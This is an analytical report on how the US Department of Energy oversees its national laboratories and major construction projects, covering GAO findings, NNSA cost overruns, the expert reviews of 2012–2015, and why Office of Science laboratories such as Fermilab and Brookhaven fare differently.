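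Officials in the Office of Science told GAO that directors had already been reviewing and approving the same documents before sending them to Washington. If the federal official almost always agreed, the second approval added little but delay, and officials could spend that time on troubled projects. The director of Jefferson Lab in Virginia gave an example from outside construction, a request to occupy an existing building that was approved in a few days instead of the usual six months.

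The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the savings. DOE announced that the reforms would save "at least hundreds of millions" of dollars. The Office of Science told GAO that it had no estimate of the savings from delegation and no plans to make one.

The NNSA's record also offers little support for the idea that projects under $300 million are safe to leave alone. Eight of the 16 projects with baselines started below that figure, and together they were 27 per cent over budget by June 2025, compared with 35 per cent for the larger ones. Building at nuclear sites is harder than at most science laboratories, so Wagner's threshold may still be reasonable for an office block at Argonne. But the comparison suggests that hazard and novelty should count for as much as price, and the Office of Science seems to have thought so when it chose which projects to keep.

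### The case for independent review

GAO accepts that reviews take time, but it argues that holding fewer of them could leave DOE with less reliable estimates and later warning of trouble. Its best evidence comes from the Office of Science, where it found in 2008 that frequent peer reviews had helped catch problems before they affected cost or schedule. The reviews helped the office get off GAO's High-Risk List in 2009, but DOE is now relaxing the practice.

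A reliable estimate can also help a sponsor decide when to cancel a project. The NNSA spent years building a plant at Savannah River to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. In 2014 DOE expected it to cost $7.7 billion. A later estimate of $17.2 billion substantially met GAO's standards, and GAO says this finding contributed to DOE's decision to cancel the plant in 2018.

Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the Democratic appropriators who asked for GAO's review, pointed out that by DOE's own tracking 53 per cent of its project portfolio, worth over $24 billion, was missing its cost or schedule targets. That figure helps their case less than it seems to, because those projects went wrong while the old requirements were in force, as did the Uranium Processing Facility. Project reviews therefore do not guarantee success, and the figure cannot show whether the projects would have done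 worse without them.

As with accident reports, DOE loses more by giving up the information in a review than by giving up an approval, because the Office of Science can hardly take a project back from a director without knowing that it is failing.

The same problem affects the middle group of projects, those from $300 million to $1 billion. They lose some reviews only if they are going well, but officials may need a review to find out whether they are. The Uranium Processing Facility's reports did not reveal its problems in time. Annual peer reviews are the most vulnerable to being cut, because they are not tied to a critical decision. Eight laboratory projects of this size are already under construction, with schedules of about 5 to 12 years, so each could lose several annual reviews. Officials can still order a peer review if they are worried, but they may not have the staff to run one.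 According to GAO, DOE's Office of Project Management, which had agreed to carry out independent assessments for another office, has lost about 60 per cent of its staff.

### How DOE plans to judge the change

GAO found that neither DOE nor the NNSA had set goals for judging the changes. Both intended to rely on the yearly evaluations of operators, which assess one site at a time. GAO recommended department-wide goals and measures, and DOE agreed. By 30 September 2027, DOE intends to compare the cost and schedule performance of streamlined projects with that of similar projects under the traditional rules.

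Comparing delegated projects with the others will probably make the reform look better than it is. The Office of Science delegated the projects it trusted and kept some that were already in trouble, so the delegated projects should do better regardless of who approves them. In January 2026, only four of the 20 delegated projects still needed a baseline, so the decisions that largely determine cost had already been made for the other 16. DOE has also assigned the Office of Science, which made most of the delegations, to assess the results. A fairer test would follow new projects from the start and count the reviews each one skipped.

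### Construction, clean-up and research

Most of the evidence behind DOE's place on the High-Risk List comes from outside its laboratories, although the list is often cited as proof that DOE cannot control them. Of the $4.8 billion in overruns, about $4.1 billion arose at Y-12, a production plant. The Nevada site accounts for $661 million, Pantex for $72 million, and Los Alamos, the only laboratory with projects in this group, for $12 million. The Los Alamos figure will rise if, as officials expect, a $1.9 billion project to install plutonium equipment there exceeds its baseline.

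The ten laboratories under the Office of Science have been off the high-risk list since 2009. The weapons laboratories are still on it, as part of the NNSA, for their contracts and building projects. None of the five criteria covers whether a laboratory chose the right experiments or did them well.

The methods do not carry over easily to research either. Order 413.3B fixes a project's scope, cost and date in advance and measures departures from them. A research program has no equivalent baseline, since a team that delivers every report on time may have discovered nothing, and showing that a promising idea is wrong may be excellent work even if it takes the whole budget. The overruns are therefore a poor argument for giving officials more say over research, but a better one for giving DOE its own cost estimators, because an operator's figures can mislead a sponsor about a laboratory's budget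 as easily as about a building.

Research and construction meet at the first critical decision, CD-0, which determines whether the government needs a new instrument that a laboratory wants. That question is part of the "what" that the sponsor is supposed to decide. The 20 delegated projects had all passed CD-0 by January 2026. If later delegations cover new instruments from the beginning, a director could approve both the need for a $250 million machine and the plan for building it. Congress and the program office would still control the money, but they would be deciding whether to fund a need that the operator had certified.

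## What did the reviews of the 2010s conclude, and where did they disagree?

Between 2012 and 2015, five groups of outside experts studied DOE's laboratories and mostly advised the department to interfere less. GAO and the Inspector General, by contrast, have spent decades asking DOE to keep a closer watch on its contractors' spending, security and safety. The expert groups broadly agreed that the department and its laboratories no longer trusted each other, but disagreed about whether to fix this with a new law, a different contract or better conduct on both sides.

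| Review | Who asked for it | Subject | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 2012 and 2013 | Congress | The three weapons laboratories | Rebuild the partnership and stop directing details |
| National Academy of Public Administration, 2013 | Congress | DOE's oversight of its laboratories | Plan for the laboratories as a group and judge them on important results |
| Augustine-Mies panel, 2014 | Congress | The NNSA and its sites | Replace the NNSA with an office under the Secretary |
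| Secretary's advisory board task force, 2015 | Secretary of Energy | The national laboratories | Settle who decides what, and try out looser arrangements |
| Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, 2015 | Congress | All 17 laboratories | Agree on a short yearly plan, then give more freedom to laboratories that earn it |

### Good science, poor relations

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, examined the weapons laboratories in two stages. Its 2012 report, on management, concluded that the relationship between the NNSA and the laboratories was broken, and that excessive control of everyday work threatened the quality of their science. It also judged that safety and security at the laboratories had improved enough to no longer need special attention. Five months later, three activists broke into the Y-12 plant and reached its uranium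 building. The break-in did not refute the council's findings, which were about laboratories, but it made it hard for officials to follow the council's advice.

In its 2013 report, the council assessed the science itself and found it "healthy and vibrant". Glauthier and colleagues agreed after visiting the laboratories. This somewhat complicates the 2012 report's diagnosis, because laboratories in a broken relationship with their sponsor were still doing good work. The harm may take years to appear, as good scientists leave or stop applying. It may also take the form of delays and added cost, so that a team does an excellent experiment a year late. Or the complaints may have overstated the damage. The later reviews repeated the diagnosis of a broken relationship without establishing which explanation was right.

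In January 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration published its own review. It reported that the NNSA doubted whether its laboratories' assurance systems were mature enough to replace inspections. It also found that a site office's willingness to rely on such a system depended on trust between its staff and the laboratory's. But good relations with an operator don't show that its systems work, and under DOE's own policies the reliance was supposed to depend on documented tests.

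### Who should own the weapons mission?

Congress asked the next panel to examine the whole nuclear weapons complex and to consider alternatives to how the government ran it. The co-chairs were Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. In *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Augustine (2016) told a House subcommittee that the panel had relied on its twelve members' decades of experience in the field and on thousands of pages of documents.

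Augustine and Mies (2014) assured Congress in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* that the American nuclear deterrent was still viable. In their final report that November, they warned that inefficient and ineffective governance put the weapons complex at risk over the long term.

Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, traced the trouble to the end of the Cold War, after which presidents and Congress paid less attention to nuclear weapons. The law that created the NNSA had made things worse by setting up a separate organisation inside DOE from which the Secretary was supposed to stand back. But the weapons mission took more than 40 per cent of the department's budget, carried its worst safety and security risks, and required the Secretary to vouch personally for the weapons to the President every year. Mies thought no Secretary could be expected to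 give up control of such a mission. As a result, DOE and the NNSA had overlapping staffs, and it was often unclear who could make decisions.

The panel wanted Congress to replace the NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside the department. The Secretary would set policy, and a director with a term of at least six years would have full authority to carry it out. Departmental specialists in subjects such as safety would advise the director but could not overrule decisions. The panel judged two alternatives, keeping the existing arrangement and making the NNSA an independent agency, to be clearly inferior. It also proposed renaming the department the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security.

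This plan would reduce the number of officials who could block a laboratory's work, but not necessarily the amount of control over it. A single powerful director might be stricter than several confused offices, though the laboratory would know whom to ask. The panel did want less control in other ways, and its 19 recommendations included fewer audits and data requests, looser budget restrictions, and the use of accepted industry standards where they fitted. It also wanted fixed fees, with longer contracts as the main reward for good work.

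### A bargain for openness

A task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board reported on the laboratories in June 2015. According to the board's *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016), the task force's main recommendation was to use the department's Laboratory Policy Council to settle who was responsible for what. The task force also proposed "experiments" with looser management and called for a clear statement that helping private industry was part of the laboratories' mission. The experiments were a sensible idea because DOE could learn from one laboratory before changing the rules for the rest.

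The commission that reported in October 2015 had a wider brief. Congress wanted to know whether the laboratories duplicated one another, whether the system was the right size, how much they spent on overhead, and how DOE's supervision affected them. The nine commissioners met monthly for a year and visited all 17 laboratories. They reviewed earlier studies, collected data on inspections and budgets, and made 36 recommendations, all unanimous.

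Most of those recommendations followed from an argument about trust. The contracts depend on the government setting goals and leaving the methods to the operator, so each side must trust the other. The commission blamed both sides for losing that trust, the laboratories for hiding problems and new ventures from DOE, and DOE for responding with detailed controls. Each side's behaviour then reinforced the other's, because a laboratory that expects DOE to overreact will report a problem late, and an official who learns of it late will want more reports next time.

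Congress contributed to the cycle by tightening its budget controls and ordering more studies after conspicuous failures at certain laboratories. When a few contractors managed poorly, DOE supervised all of them more prescriptively, including in low-risk areas such as human resources. But the commission found that Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven had far better relations with their site offices and headquarters than ten years earlier, and that burdensome and duplicated assessments were most common at the weapons laboratories.

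To break the cycle, the commission proposed that DOE and each laboratory agree on an annual operating plan of fewer than ten pages. It would list the main programs and their rough funding, the year's priorities and milestones, work for other agencies and companies, and plans for staff and buildings. Most of this information already existed in longer documents. DOE would then let the laboratory decide how to carry out the plan, within the law. The laboratory would tell DOE beforehand what it intended to do and report afterward what it had done.

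Suppose a plan sets aside $30 million for battery research and aims for a cell that lasts 2,000 charges (both figures are invented). The laboratory could drop a failing material, move two chemists to a better one and rearrange the experiments without asking DOE, as long as it kept DOE informed as it went. It would have to raise any work on hydrogen storage with DOE first, because the plan does not cover it.

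A plan like this saves time only if it replaces other approvals. A ten-page summary does not remove the battery project's work authorization, budget codes or place in the yearly evaluation. The commission warned DOE not to turn the plan into a new planning exercise. It also recommended larger blocks of funding with fewer milestones. Without this change, the plan would give a laboratory little practical freedom.

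Timing is a harder problem, because a laboratory that admits a fault may immediately lose fee or face new milestones, while the freedom it hopes to earn comes later and depends on officials who may have left by then. The commission wanted openness and freedom to grow together, but it did not say how DOE should treat the first laboratory to report an embarrassing fault. A rule against cutting the fee for minor faults that a laboratory reported promptly would have made the bargain more believable.

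### The watchdog's objection

POGO thought the commission had misjudged the three weapons laboratories. It pointed out that Lawrence Livermore had accumulated more than $81 million in fines over 20 years and that Sandia had repeatedly used public money for illegal lobbying. At a Senate hearing, James Lankford asked the commission's co-chair how calls for trust fitted with reports of 76 thefts at Los Alamos that year. Dianne Feinstein said that less oversight was a problem when the NNSA had underestimated its costs by billions.

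POGO particularly disliked the recommendation that federal officials make "maximum use" of assessments by site offices and the laboratories themselves. It argued that GAO and the Inspector General had repeatedly uncovered waste and abuse that site offices had not. The misleading reports from Y-12's site office support this point.

The commission answered that laboratories that earned DOE's trust should get more freedom, while the others should remain under heavier control. That meets much of the objection, because a laboratory with repeated thefts should not qualify. The commission also proposed replacing DOE rules with ordinary federal, state and industry standards, but only for work that was unclassified and neither nuclear nor highly hazardous.

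But some of its other recommendations had no such condition. It recommended that DOE give laboratories more discretion "whenever possible" and rely on local assessments at all laboratories, with "appropriate verification". An official could easily adopt the general advice and neglect the verification. Treating laboratories differently also requires officials to tell good operators from bad ones and to defend unequal treatment when a state's senators complain.

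POGO and the commission disagreed less than POGO's tone suggests. POGO accepted that the commission's advice would benefit the other laboratories, and it liked the proposals to end incentive fees and to have independent "red teams" look for flaws in construction projects. Their main disagreement was over closing or merging weapons sites, which POGO thought would save money and make the NNSA easier to manage. The commission wanted to keep the weapons laboratories separate. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore both design nuclear warheads, and the commission valued a second opinion on work that nobody can fully test.

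### A law, a contract or a change of conduct?

The Augustine-Mies panel relied most heavily on a change in the law, which has a definite date and is easy to verify. But Congress had also created the NNSA by law to fix poor management, and 14 years later the panel proposed abolishing it. Mies thought Congress had been naive to expect a new organisation to solve the problem without a change in DOE's culture. His criticism is also a reason to be cautious about the panel's own proposal, because most of the same officials would have worked in the new office.

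A contract can change details that the law doesn't address, such as who approves a foreign visitor. DOE can also change one laboratory's contract at a time and compare the results. Glauthier (2016) praised a new contract at SLAC, a California laboratory run by Stanford University, as a valuable trial of this approach. The contract replaced DOE directives with Stanford's policies in areas such as personnel and computer security. But a contract cannot stop officials from asking for unnecessary reports or make a laboratory director tell Washington bad news.

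The commission relied most on conduct. It recommended changes to contracts and budgets but expected them to work only if people on both sides behaved like partners. That may well be true, and it explains why newly written rules so often disappoint. But conduct is harder to check than contracts or budgets, because a Secretary can announce a new partnership and still require every existing approval. The next Secretary can also abandon the partnership without changing any rules.

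The reviews offered little evidence for choosing between these remedies. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board endorsed the commission's report but said its conclusions would have been more convincing if it had compared the existing system with quite different ones. The commission looked closely at how the laboratories worked, but it had no similar group of laboratories managed differently for comparison.

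### What the department did in 2016

DOE published its response in February 2016. Ambrose (2016) reported in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* that the department and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission. Agreement was easy because Secretary Ernest Moniz had already revived several joint boards of DOE officials and laboratory managers, and the commission had praised these boards.

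The advisory board called the commission's report "a thorough recitation of a well-told story". It noted that the commission had set no timetable and had not said which DOE office should carry out each recommendation. Without a responsible office, a good recommendation could go unimplemented for years. The board warned that "bureaucratic interests" greatly delayed such changes unless the Secretary intervened directly.

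In November 2016 Glauthier, who co-chaired the commission with Jared Cohon, sent Moniz a progress report. The two had visited four laboratories and interviewed officials at DOE, in Congress and at the White House. Glauthier found improvements. The department had cut the number of directives undergoing major revision from 90 to 24 that year. Each program office had appointed one person to screen requests for data. DOE had also offered a larger fixed fee and a smaller incentive fee in the competition to run Sandia.

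Much less had changed in daily work. A new policy on assurance systems was expected to cut the site office's inspections and audits at one weapons laboratory by as much as 40 per cent, but Glauthier saw little sign of change at two other sites. One laboratory had obtained certification under international standards, which was supposed to make some federal checks unnecessary, but both the certifiers and DOE now inspected it.

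Only a couple of pilot projects used anything like the annual agreements central to the commission's plan. Glauthier knew of no broad area where program offices and laboratories were trying to agree more firmly on goals so that laboratories could have more say over methods.

A pilot at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory shows how such an agreement could work. DOE and the laboratory agreed on the research areas and total budget for the director's discretionary projects, and the laboratory then chose the projects itself. DOE therefore kept its say over what the money was for. The benefits were modest. Scientists learned early which proposals had succeeded and could start at the beginning of the fiscal year. The laboratory was also considering making awards throughout the year instead of once.

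The department had invited Glauthier to review reforms that he had recommended and it was carrying out. Both he and the department had reasons to see progress, so his account of the missing agreements is more convincing than his praise. He worried most that the next administration would reverse the gains. Donald Trump had won the presidential election three weeks earlier, and Moniz would soon leave.

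### Four years of tracking

When Mies told Congress in February 2016 that it should not order more studies, Congress had already asked the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration to track the NNSA's reforms until 2020. That request was broadly in line with his own panel's recommendation for follow-up reviews.

The National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017) started from the Augustine-Mies findings. The panel needed a plan against which to measure progress, but it did not find the one the NNSA had written in late 2016 useful for tracking, and the agency did not rely on that plan either. In its second report, the panel urged the NNSA's new head to lead work on a strategic plan "urgently and personally", according to Defense Daily's *DoE Should Publish Plan for ‘Entire Nuclear Security Enterprise,’ National Academies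 Says*. The NNSA issued three documents in 2019, covering its strategy, its methods of governance and its schedule to 2044, but none was the implementation plan that Congress had requested.

The National Academies panel concluded in its final report that governance had improved since 2014 but that the progress was "fragile". It based this mainly on interviews, site visits and discussion groups. People at the NNSA and the operators described a less hostile relationship and clearer rules about who was responsible for what. The panel no longer considered the relationship "dysfunctional", as the Augustine-Mies panel had called it.

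The improvement was strongest among senior managers. Some laboratory scientists still did not know whose approval they needed for particular tasks, and operators' staff expected long delays whenever a decision went to headquarters. The NNSA had tried to limit unauthorised requests for data, but few of the operators' staff had noticed any relief. Several also believed they would be blamed for any problem, which gave them a reason to avoid risks even when the NNSA encouraged them to take some.

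The most concrete evidence was a list of 91 burdensome requirements that the NNSA had drawn up with help from the operators. Of these, 33 concerned security and 14 safety. DOE or the NNSA had caused 72 per cent of them, so the department could have changed most without Congress. The agency committed to reviewing 16 in 2019, though a review would not necessarily remove a requirement. At that rate, it would have taken nearly six years to review the whole list once.

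The panel also found that staff often could not say where a requirement came from. In some cases, and perhaps many, the operator's own managers had imposed it, sometimes because they thought the NNSA wanted it. This complicates the usual complaint about federal micromanagement, because canceling a DOE rule does not reduce a scientist's paperwork if the operator keeps its own version.

Interviews can reasonably show whether people trust one another, but they are weaker evidence of whether the trust is deserved. For example, NNSA officials had thought highly of Y-12's operator in early 2012. The panel had firmer evidence on costs. It credited independent analysis and peer review with leading to redesigns of major projects that saved billions of dollars. One of its two examples was the Uranium Processing Facility. The redesign may well have been cheaper than the earlier plan, but the management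 improvements the panel praised did not prevent the facility's later overrun.

The panel disagreed with its predecessor about the need for a new law. It recommended leaving the NNSA where it was, judging that working relations with DOE had improved enough that the disruption of a reorganisation would outweigh the likely benefit. It did want Congress to give the agency's head a fixed term. The NNSA had gone without a confirmed head four times since 2000, for an average of 247 days, and reforms of this kind often take years. The panel's co-chair, Jonathan Breul, said in Defense Daily's *National Academies Panel Recommends Fixed Term for NNSA Administration* that the recommendations followed a "vigorous debate".

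The panel asked the NNSA to put a senior career official in charge of reform and to set measures that outsiders could check. GAO was still asking for such measures in 2025.

### Why the same advice keeps returning

The commission found that more than 50 earlier reports had made very similar criticisms and that none had led to comprehensive change. Mies said there was "little new" in his own panel's report. POGO hoped the commission's report would be shelved like the 54 before it.

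Part of the explanation is that senior officials have little time to finish what they start. Moniz took the subject seriously, but he had about a year between the commission's report and the end of the administration. The commission proposed a small standing body to track its recommendations and advise Congress, so that reform would not depend on one Secretary. The advisory board preferred to give the tracking to DOE's three under secretaries, which would have had the officials responsible for the changes check their own work. A year later, Glauthier was still recommending that Congress explore creating an independent body at the National Academies.

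The advice is also difficult to carry out or check. An official can cancel an order or move a contracting officer, but a recommendation to "restore trust" has no clear point of completion. The commission named a responsible party for each recommendation, but often named only "DOE". An agency can accept such a recommendation, set up a working group and report progress for years without finishing the work.

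Accidents also undo the reforms. Even an official who agrees that a rule should be removed may leave that to a successor, who would then take the blame if something went wrong.

The 50 reports are much weaker evidence for the case than 50 separate investigations would be, because the reviewers were not independent of one another. Augustine co-chaired the 2014 panel and then sat on the 2015 commission, which cited the panel's findings with approval. Richard Meserve, another commissioner, and Mies later led a group that checked DOE's progress on both reports. The advisory board endorsed the commission's findings partly because they agreed with those of the board's own task force.

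Many reviewers also came from organizations that run laboratories. Glauthier and Cohon (2016) told Congress that the President's science advisers had drawn up the list of possible commissioners. The *Interim Report of the Commission*, from the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, names institutions including the Aerospace Corporation, the California Institute of Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, all of which operate research centers for other federal agencies. Lockheed Martin, Augustine's former company, ran Sandia at the time. Donald Levy, a member of the panel that tracked the NNSA's reforms, came from the University of Chicago, which is affiliated with the operator of Argonne.

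People with this background have waited for pointless approvals and know the harm they do. They are less likely to have spent a career uncovering what operators conceal, so there is good reason to expect them to lean towards the laboratories.

Sympathy for the operators does not fully explain these findings. The commission criticized laboratories for secrecy and for competing for territory, which an advocate for the operators would have left out. Glauthier was a former deputy secretary of energy, and the public administrators who reported in 2013, who were not mainly laboratory people, also found mistrust. This agreement is stronger evidence that the relationship is bad than that fewer inspections would improve it.

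The auditors, GAO and the Inspector General, also lean one way, because they compare what an agency does with what its rules require. They usually find missing controls and seldom recommend removing any. Their advice has been as repetitive as the commissions' and often contradicts it. DOE has therefore always had a respectable report to justify what it wanted to do next, whether tightening control after an accident or loosening it when money was short.

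Both groups agree that DOE needs more capable federal staff. Skilled staff would help under either approach, because they could check more when necessary and would know what they could safely leave alone.

DOE presented its August 2026 directives as a response to such advice, and several of the changes resemble what the commission wanted. But the commission wanted to give more freedom to laboratories that earned it and that told DOE more about their work, whereas the new directives apply across the laboratories, plants and sites regardless of their records.

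## Why do the Office of Science laboratories get on better with the department?

The commission that reported in 2015 thought some laboratories had already earned more freedom, most of them among the ten under the Office of Science. All ten answer to the same Secretary as the weapons laboratories and work under the same type of contract. If they get on better with DOE, the contract alone cannot explain why relations are worse elsewhere.

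The commission's second volume, published by the Department of Energy, compared how laboratories and their site offices used contractor assurance systems. The Office of Science laboratories did best, followed by the energy laboratories and then the weapons laboratories, with exceptions in both directions. The ranking relied heavily on interviews, so it is better evidence of how well people worked together than of how safe or productive the laboratories were. Cherry Murray, one of the nine commissioners, was running the Office of Science by February 2016, as Ambrose noted, but she took the job after the commission had finished its report.

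### What the office does

Every year each of the ten laboratories writes a ten-year plan with the office. The laboratory's leaders describe their goals for it, the obstacles and what they will need. The two sides then agree on new research directions and on the skills and equipment to build up or maintain. When the laboratory later proposes a new instrument, the official who receives the proposal has probably already discussed it.

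The laboratories have less influence over the office's own choices. The commission found that they were often absent from discussions of the office's overall direction, priorities and funding. The Office of Nuclear Energy had gone further by involving all the relevant laboratories in revising its research roadmap.

The Office of Science also has committees of outside scientists judge each of its programs at least every three years. In 2013 the nuclear physics office compared all its grants at once and phased out about 25 per cent of the least competitive, according to Glauthier and colleagues. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, outside reviewers make the sponsor more likely to know which project is best, without requiring it to employ all the experts itself.

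For its yearly evaluations, the Office of Science asks every organisation that spends more than $1 million at a laboratory for its opinion, and gives more weight to those that spend more. Officials then meet to compare the proposed scores for all ten laboratories, one goal at a time, which makes it harder for one site office to grade more harshly than the rest.

Since 2010 the office has also run peer reviews of the laboratories' assurance systems. At Brookhaven the reviewers judged the system effective but wanted the operator to explain better how its board of directors checked that it was. In its own presentation, the operator said that preparing for the review had helped because it had updated the system's documents jointly with the site office. According to one of the commission's two volumes, the reviews overall found varying degrees of adequacy, but according to the other, they gave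 assurance of rigorous systems everywhere. The NNSA's reviewers had passed Y-12, so the first account gives more reason to trust the office's reviewers, because it suggests they were willing to find fault.

Other changes made it clearer whom a laboratory had to satisfy. A single contact screens data requests for all ten laboratories. The office's support centers had authority over the site offices until about 2012, but now only assist them. At Oak Ridge, the contracting officer began reporting to the site office manager in 2009. The commission found that this kind of change had greatly reduced earlier problems.

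The Office of Science loosened some controls but still split its money into almost as many allotments as the weapons program did, so finely divided budgets do not by themselves ruin a laboratory's relationship with the department.

### Are there really fewer overseers?

The commission reported that some site offices had halved their staff as assurance systems took over part of the work. At SLAC and Berkeley, managers reviewed what their offices needed to do, left vacancies unfilled and shared out the duties. The commission judged that both offices still met all their federal responsibilities.

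The commission contrasted these offices with the weapons laboratories' site offices, which had more than 80 people each. But the weapons laboratories are much larger, so the table divides the commission's site office figures by the 2014 laboratory staff numbers in *Securing America's Future* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015).

| Laboratory | Steward | Site office staff | Per 1,000 laboratory staff |
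|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Office of Science | 19.5 | 5.6 |
| Argonne | Office of Science | 25 | 7.4 |
| Sandia | NNSA | 81 | 7.4 |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | 34 | 7.9 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | 86 | 9.1 |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 40 | 9.3 |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | 27 | 9.6 |
| Livermore | NNSA | 83 | 14.6 |
| Princeton | Office of Science | 9 | 19.6 |

There were about 8.5 site office staff per 1,000 laboratory employees across the ten Office of Science laboratories, compared with 9.5 at the three weapons laboratories, where only Livermore stands out. These figures leave out the support centers. The NNSA's centers had 921 people and the Office of Science's had 281, though many of them did headquarters work unrelated to any laboratory. Still, the number of local overseers explains little of the difference in relations, and how they spend their time probably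 matters more.

A small office can also lack skills. When the Princeton laboratory prepared to restart its main fusion experiment after a two-year shutdown, the Office of Science found that the local site office lacked the necessary project management experience, and brought in managers from the Brookhaven site office. The commission praised this as an example of adjusting oversight to risk. The extra supervision was sensible, but it did not catch a fault in one of the machine's magnet coils, and the coil failed in July 2016 after about ten weeks of operation. The laboratory's director resigned that September.

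### Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest

Laboratories are difficult to compare because they differ in so many ways. Changes within a single laboratory are more informative, and the commission named two laboratories whose relations with the site office and headquarters were much stronger in 2015 than ten years earlier.

Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, is the clearer case. Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, has run it since 1965, and the Office of Science was its steward throughout the decade. The laboratory kept working with radioactive materials and on national security. The improvement therefore cannot be due to a new operator or a switch to safer work.

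Brookhaven had changed more, as DOE had dismissed its operator in 1997 and closed its research reactor two years later. Both events came well before the decade in question, but a new operator may need years to repair relations with officials and neighbours. In March 2015 the laboratory finished a large X-ray source $2 million under its $912 million budget. Good management was only part of the reason, because a construction slump and early stimulus money also helped.

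The timing is consistent with the office's practices having improved relations. The office redesigned its yearly evaluation in 2006, and in 2010 it rewrote the contract clause on assurance systems and began the peer reviews. But the commission gave no measurements of the improvement and did not say what caused it. It also singled out two successes, and the case for the practices would be weaker if relations stayed the same at other laboratories under the same practices.

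### Is the work simply easier to supervise?

Most Office of Science projects do not have to meet the safety standards for nuclear facilities, and little of the office's research is secret, so an official at a particle accelerator can be relaxed about things that would alarm an official at a plutonium plant. This is the most obvious rival explanation for the better relationship, and evidence from a few laboratories helps to test it.

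Argonne had repeatedly broken federal rules on nuclear safety and radiation protection since before 2005, and traditional inspections had not fixed the problem. As the new contractor assurance system came in, the University of Chicago became more involved in running the laboratory, and the site office worked with both until Argonne complied. Some headquarters officials had taken the violations as proof that contractor assurance was failing. People at the site replied that the system had made the problems easier to see.

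The Argonne case shows that cooperation can survive a serious safety problem, but not that the assurance system solved the problem, because the university's greater involvement might have been enough to solve it. The site office also defended the laboratory to DOE's enforcement staff. This helped the staff understand the laboratory's progress, but it would have been dangerous if the site office had been wrong.

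Idaho National Laboratory is a better test because it does hazardous nuclear work under a different steward, the Office of Nuclear Energy. It adapted the Office of Science's approach to assurance. The commission called it a top performer with a good relationship with its site office, so nuclear hazards do not make distrust inevitable. The evidence comes from interviews with the laboratory and the two federal offices that supervised it, all of which had helped build the assurance system.

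Good relations also do not guarantee safety. Oak Ridge, an Office of Science laboratory with a research reactor, appears to have been among the nine sites in the 2024 study that found widespread weaknesses in how operators handled safety problems.

The nature of the work matters more for construction. Of the 68 projects that the office completed between 2002 and 2014, 64 stayed within their original cost. Its record on cost helped it leave GAO's High-Risk List in 2009. But the projects' average budget was only about $68 million. An NNSA official complained that the office could save money by building "one rather than two beamlines", and that a weapons plant had no such choice. The office answered that it had made no major cuts to any project's scope after approving the baseline.

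The office also sets aside large reserves when it approves a project's baseline, typically 30 to 40 per cent for a big, complex project. That makes the baseline easier to meet, but only a federal project director can release the money, so the office keeps close control where it thinks this is useful.

Among laboratories alone, the office's advantage in construction almost disappears. In May 2015 DOE had 19 laboratory projects with approved baselines, and it expected none to miss their targets. Four belonged to the NNSA, and only one of those was at risk. The projects in serious trouble were all at sites other than laboratories.

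### Universities, fees and results that outsiders can see

Universities run many of the Office of Science laboratories, but a university operator is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good relations with the department. The University of California ran Berkeley and Los Alamos at the same time, and it was the sole operator of Los Alamos during both the Wen Ho Lee affair and the 2004 shutdown. Relations improved at Pacific Northwest under Battelle, which is not a university.

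The smaller fees at the Office of Science laboratories are a more plausible explanation. The contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore offered unusually large fees in 2015, and the commission thought this had damaged trust. But distrust at Los Alamos was already severe before a new contract in 2006 brought the larger fee. Sandia's available fee was a smaller share of its budget than the average for all the laboratories, yet the commission found the same checking of every system there as at Los Alamos and Livermore. High fees may have made relations worse without causing the original distrust.

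The last explanation is that outsiders can judge the office's results. More than 30,000 academic and industrial scientists use its machines each year, and many of them would notice if an X-ray source worked badly. Much of the evidence about a warhead is secret, so officials have fewer independent opinions to rely on and more reason to ask for paperwork.

Open science has not always produced trust, however. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, was unclassified, and physicists around the world followed its progress. Outside experts could judge the physics, but that did not settle who should control the budget, and the scientists managing the collider clashed with the DOE officials supervising them over how to run such a large project. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to $11 billion in 1993, when Congress cancelled it after about $2 billion had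 been spent.

### Trouble at Fermilab

Fermilab has nearly everything that should help a laboratory get on well with the department. It does open research in particle physics, universities have long helped to run it, its operator's fee is small, and the Office of Science is its steward. Between 2002 and 2014 it completed all ten of its projects on time and within budget.

Fermilab's next big project was a neutrino experiment that will send a beam of particles from Illinois to detectors deep underground in South Dakota. The estimated cost to DOE rose from under $2 billion in 2015 to more than $3 billion by 2022. The operator failed its yearly evaluation, and a year later, in January 2023, DOE announced a new competition for the contract. Slashdot's *Major Shake-Up Coming For Fermilab*, quoting *Science* magazine, reported that observers attributed the decision to the experiment's delays and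 rising cost, among other frustrations.

The trouble continued during the competition. WTTW News reported that the laboratory received near-failing grades for fiscal year 2024, after a year of budget mismanagement, safety concerns and leadership changes. Whistleblowers also described serious problems there. In 2025, after the new operator took over, the head of the federal site office left too. According to WTTW News' *Federal Report Card Scores Show Positive Trend for Argonne and Fermilab Contractors*, leadership and safety had improved by the next evaluation, but the laboratory still got a B, just below the pass mark, on five of its eight goals.

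Fermilab is evidence against the view that the office's methods prevent failure. The Department of Energy's *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2019) for the laboratory was meant to establish whether the operator was "managerially and operationally in control". The evaluations eventually found problems, and the office acted on the findings, but the problems still lasted several years.

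Argonne, about 20 miles away, did better than Fermilab under the same office, and the University of Chicago helps to run both. The contrast points to causes within Fermilab, such as its managers or the size of the neutrino project. The office's earlier success may have depended partly on giving Fermilab smaller projects to build.

### What the comparison cannot separate

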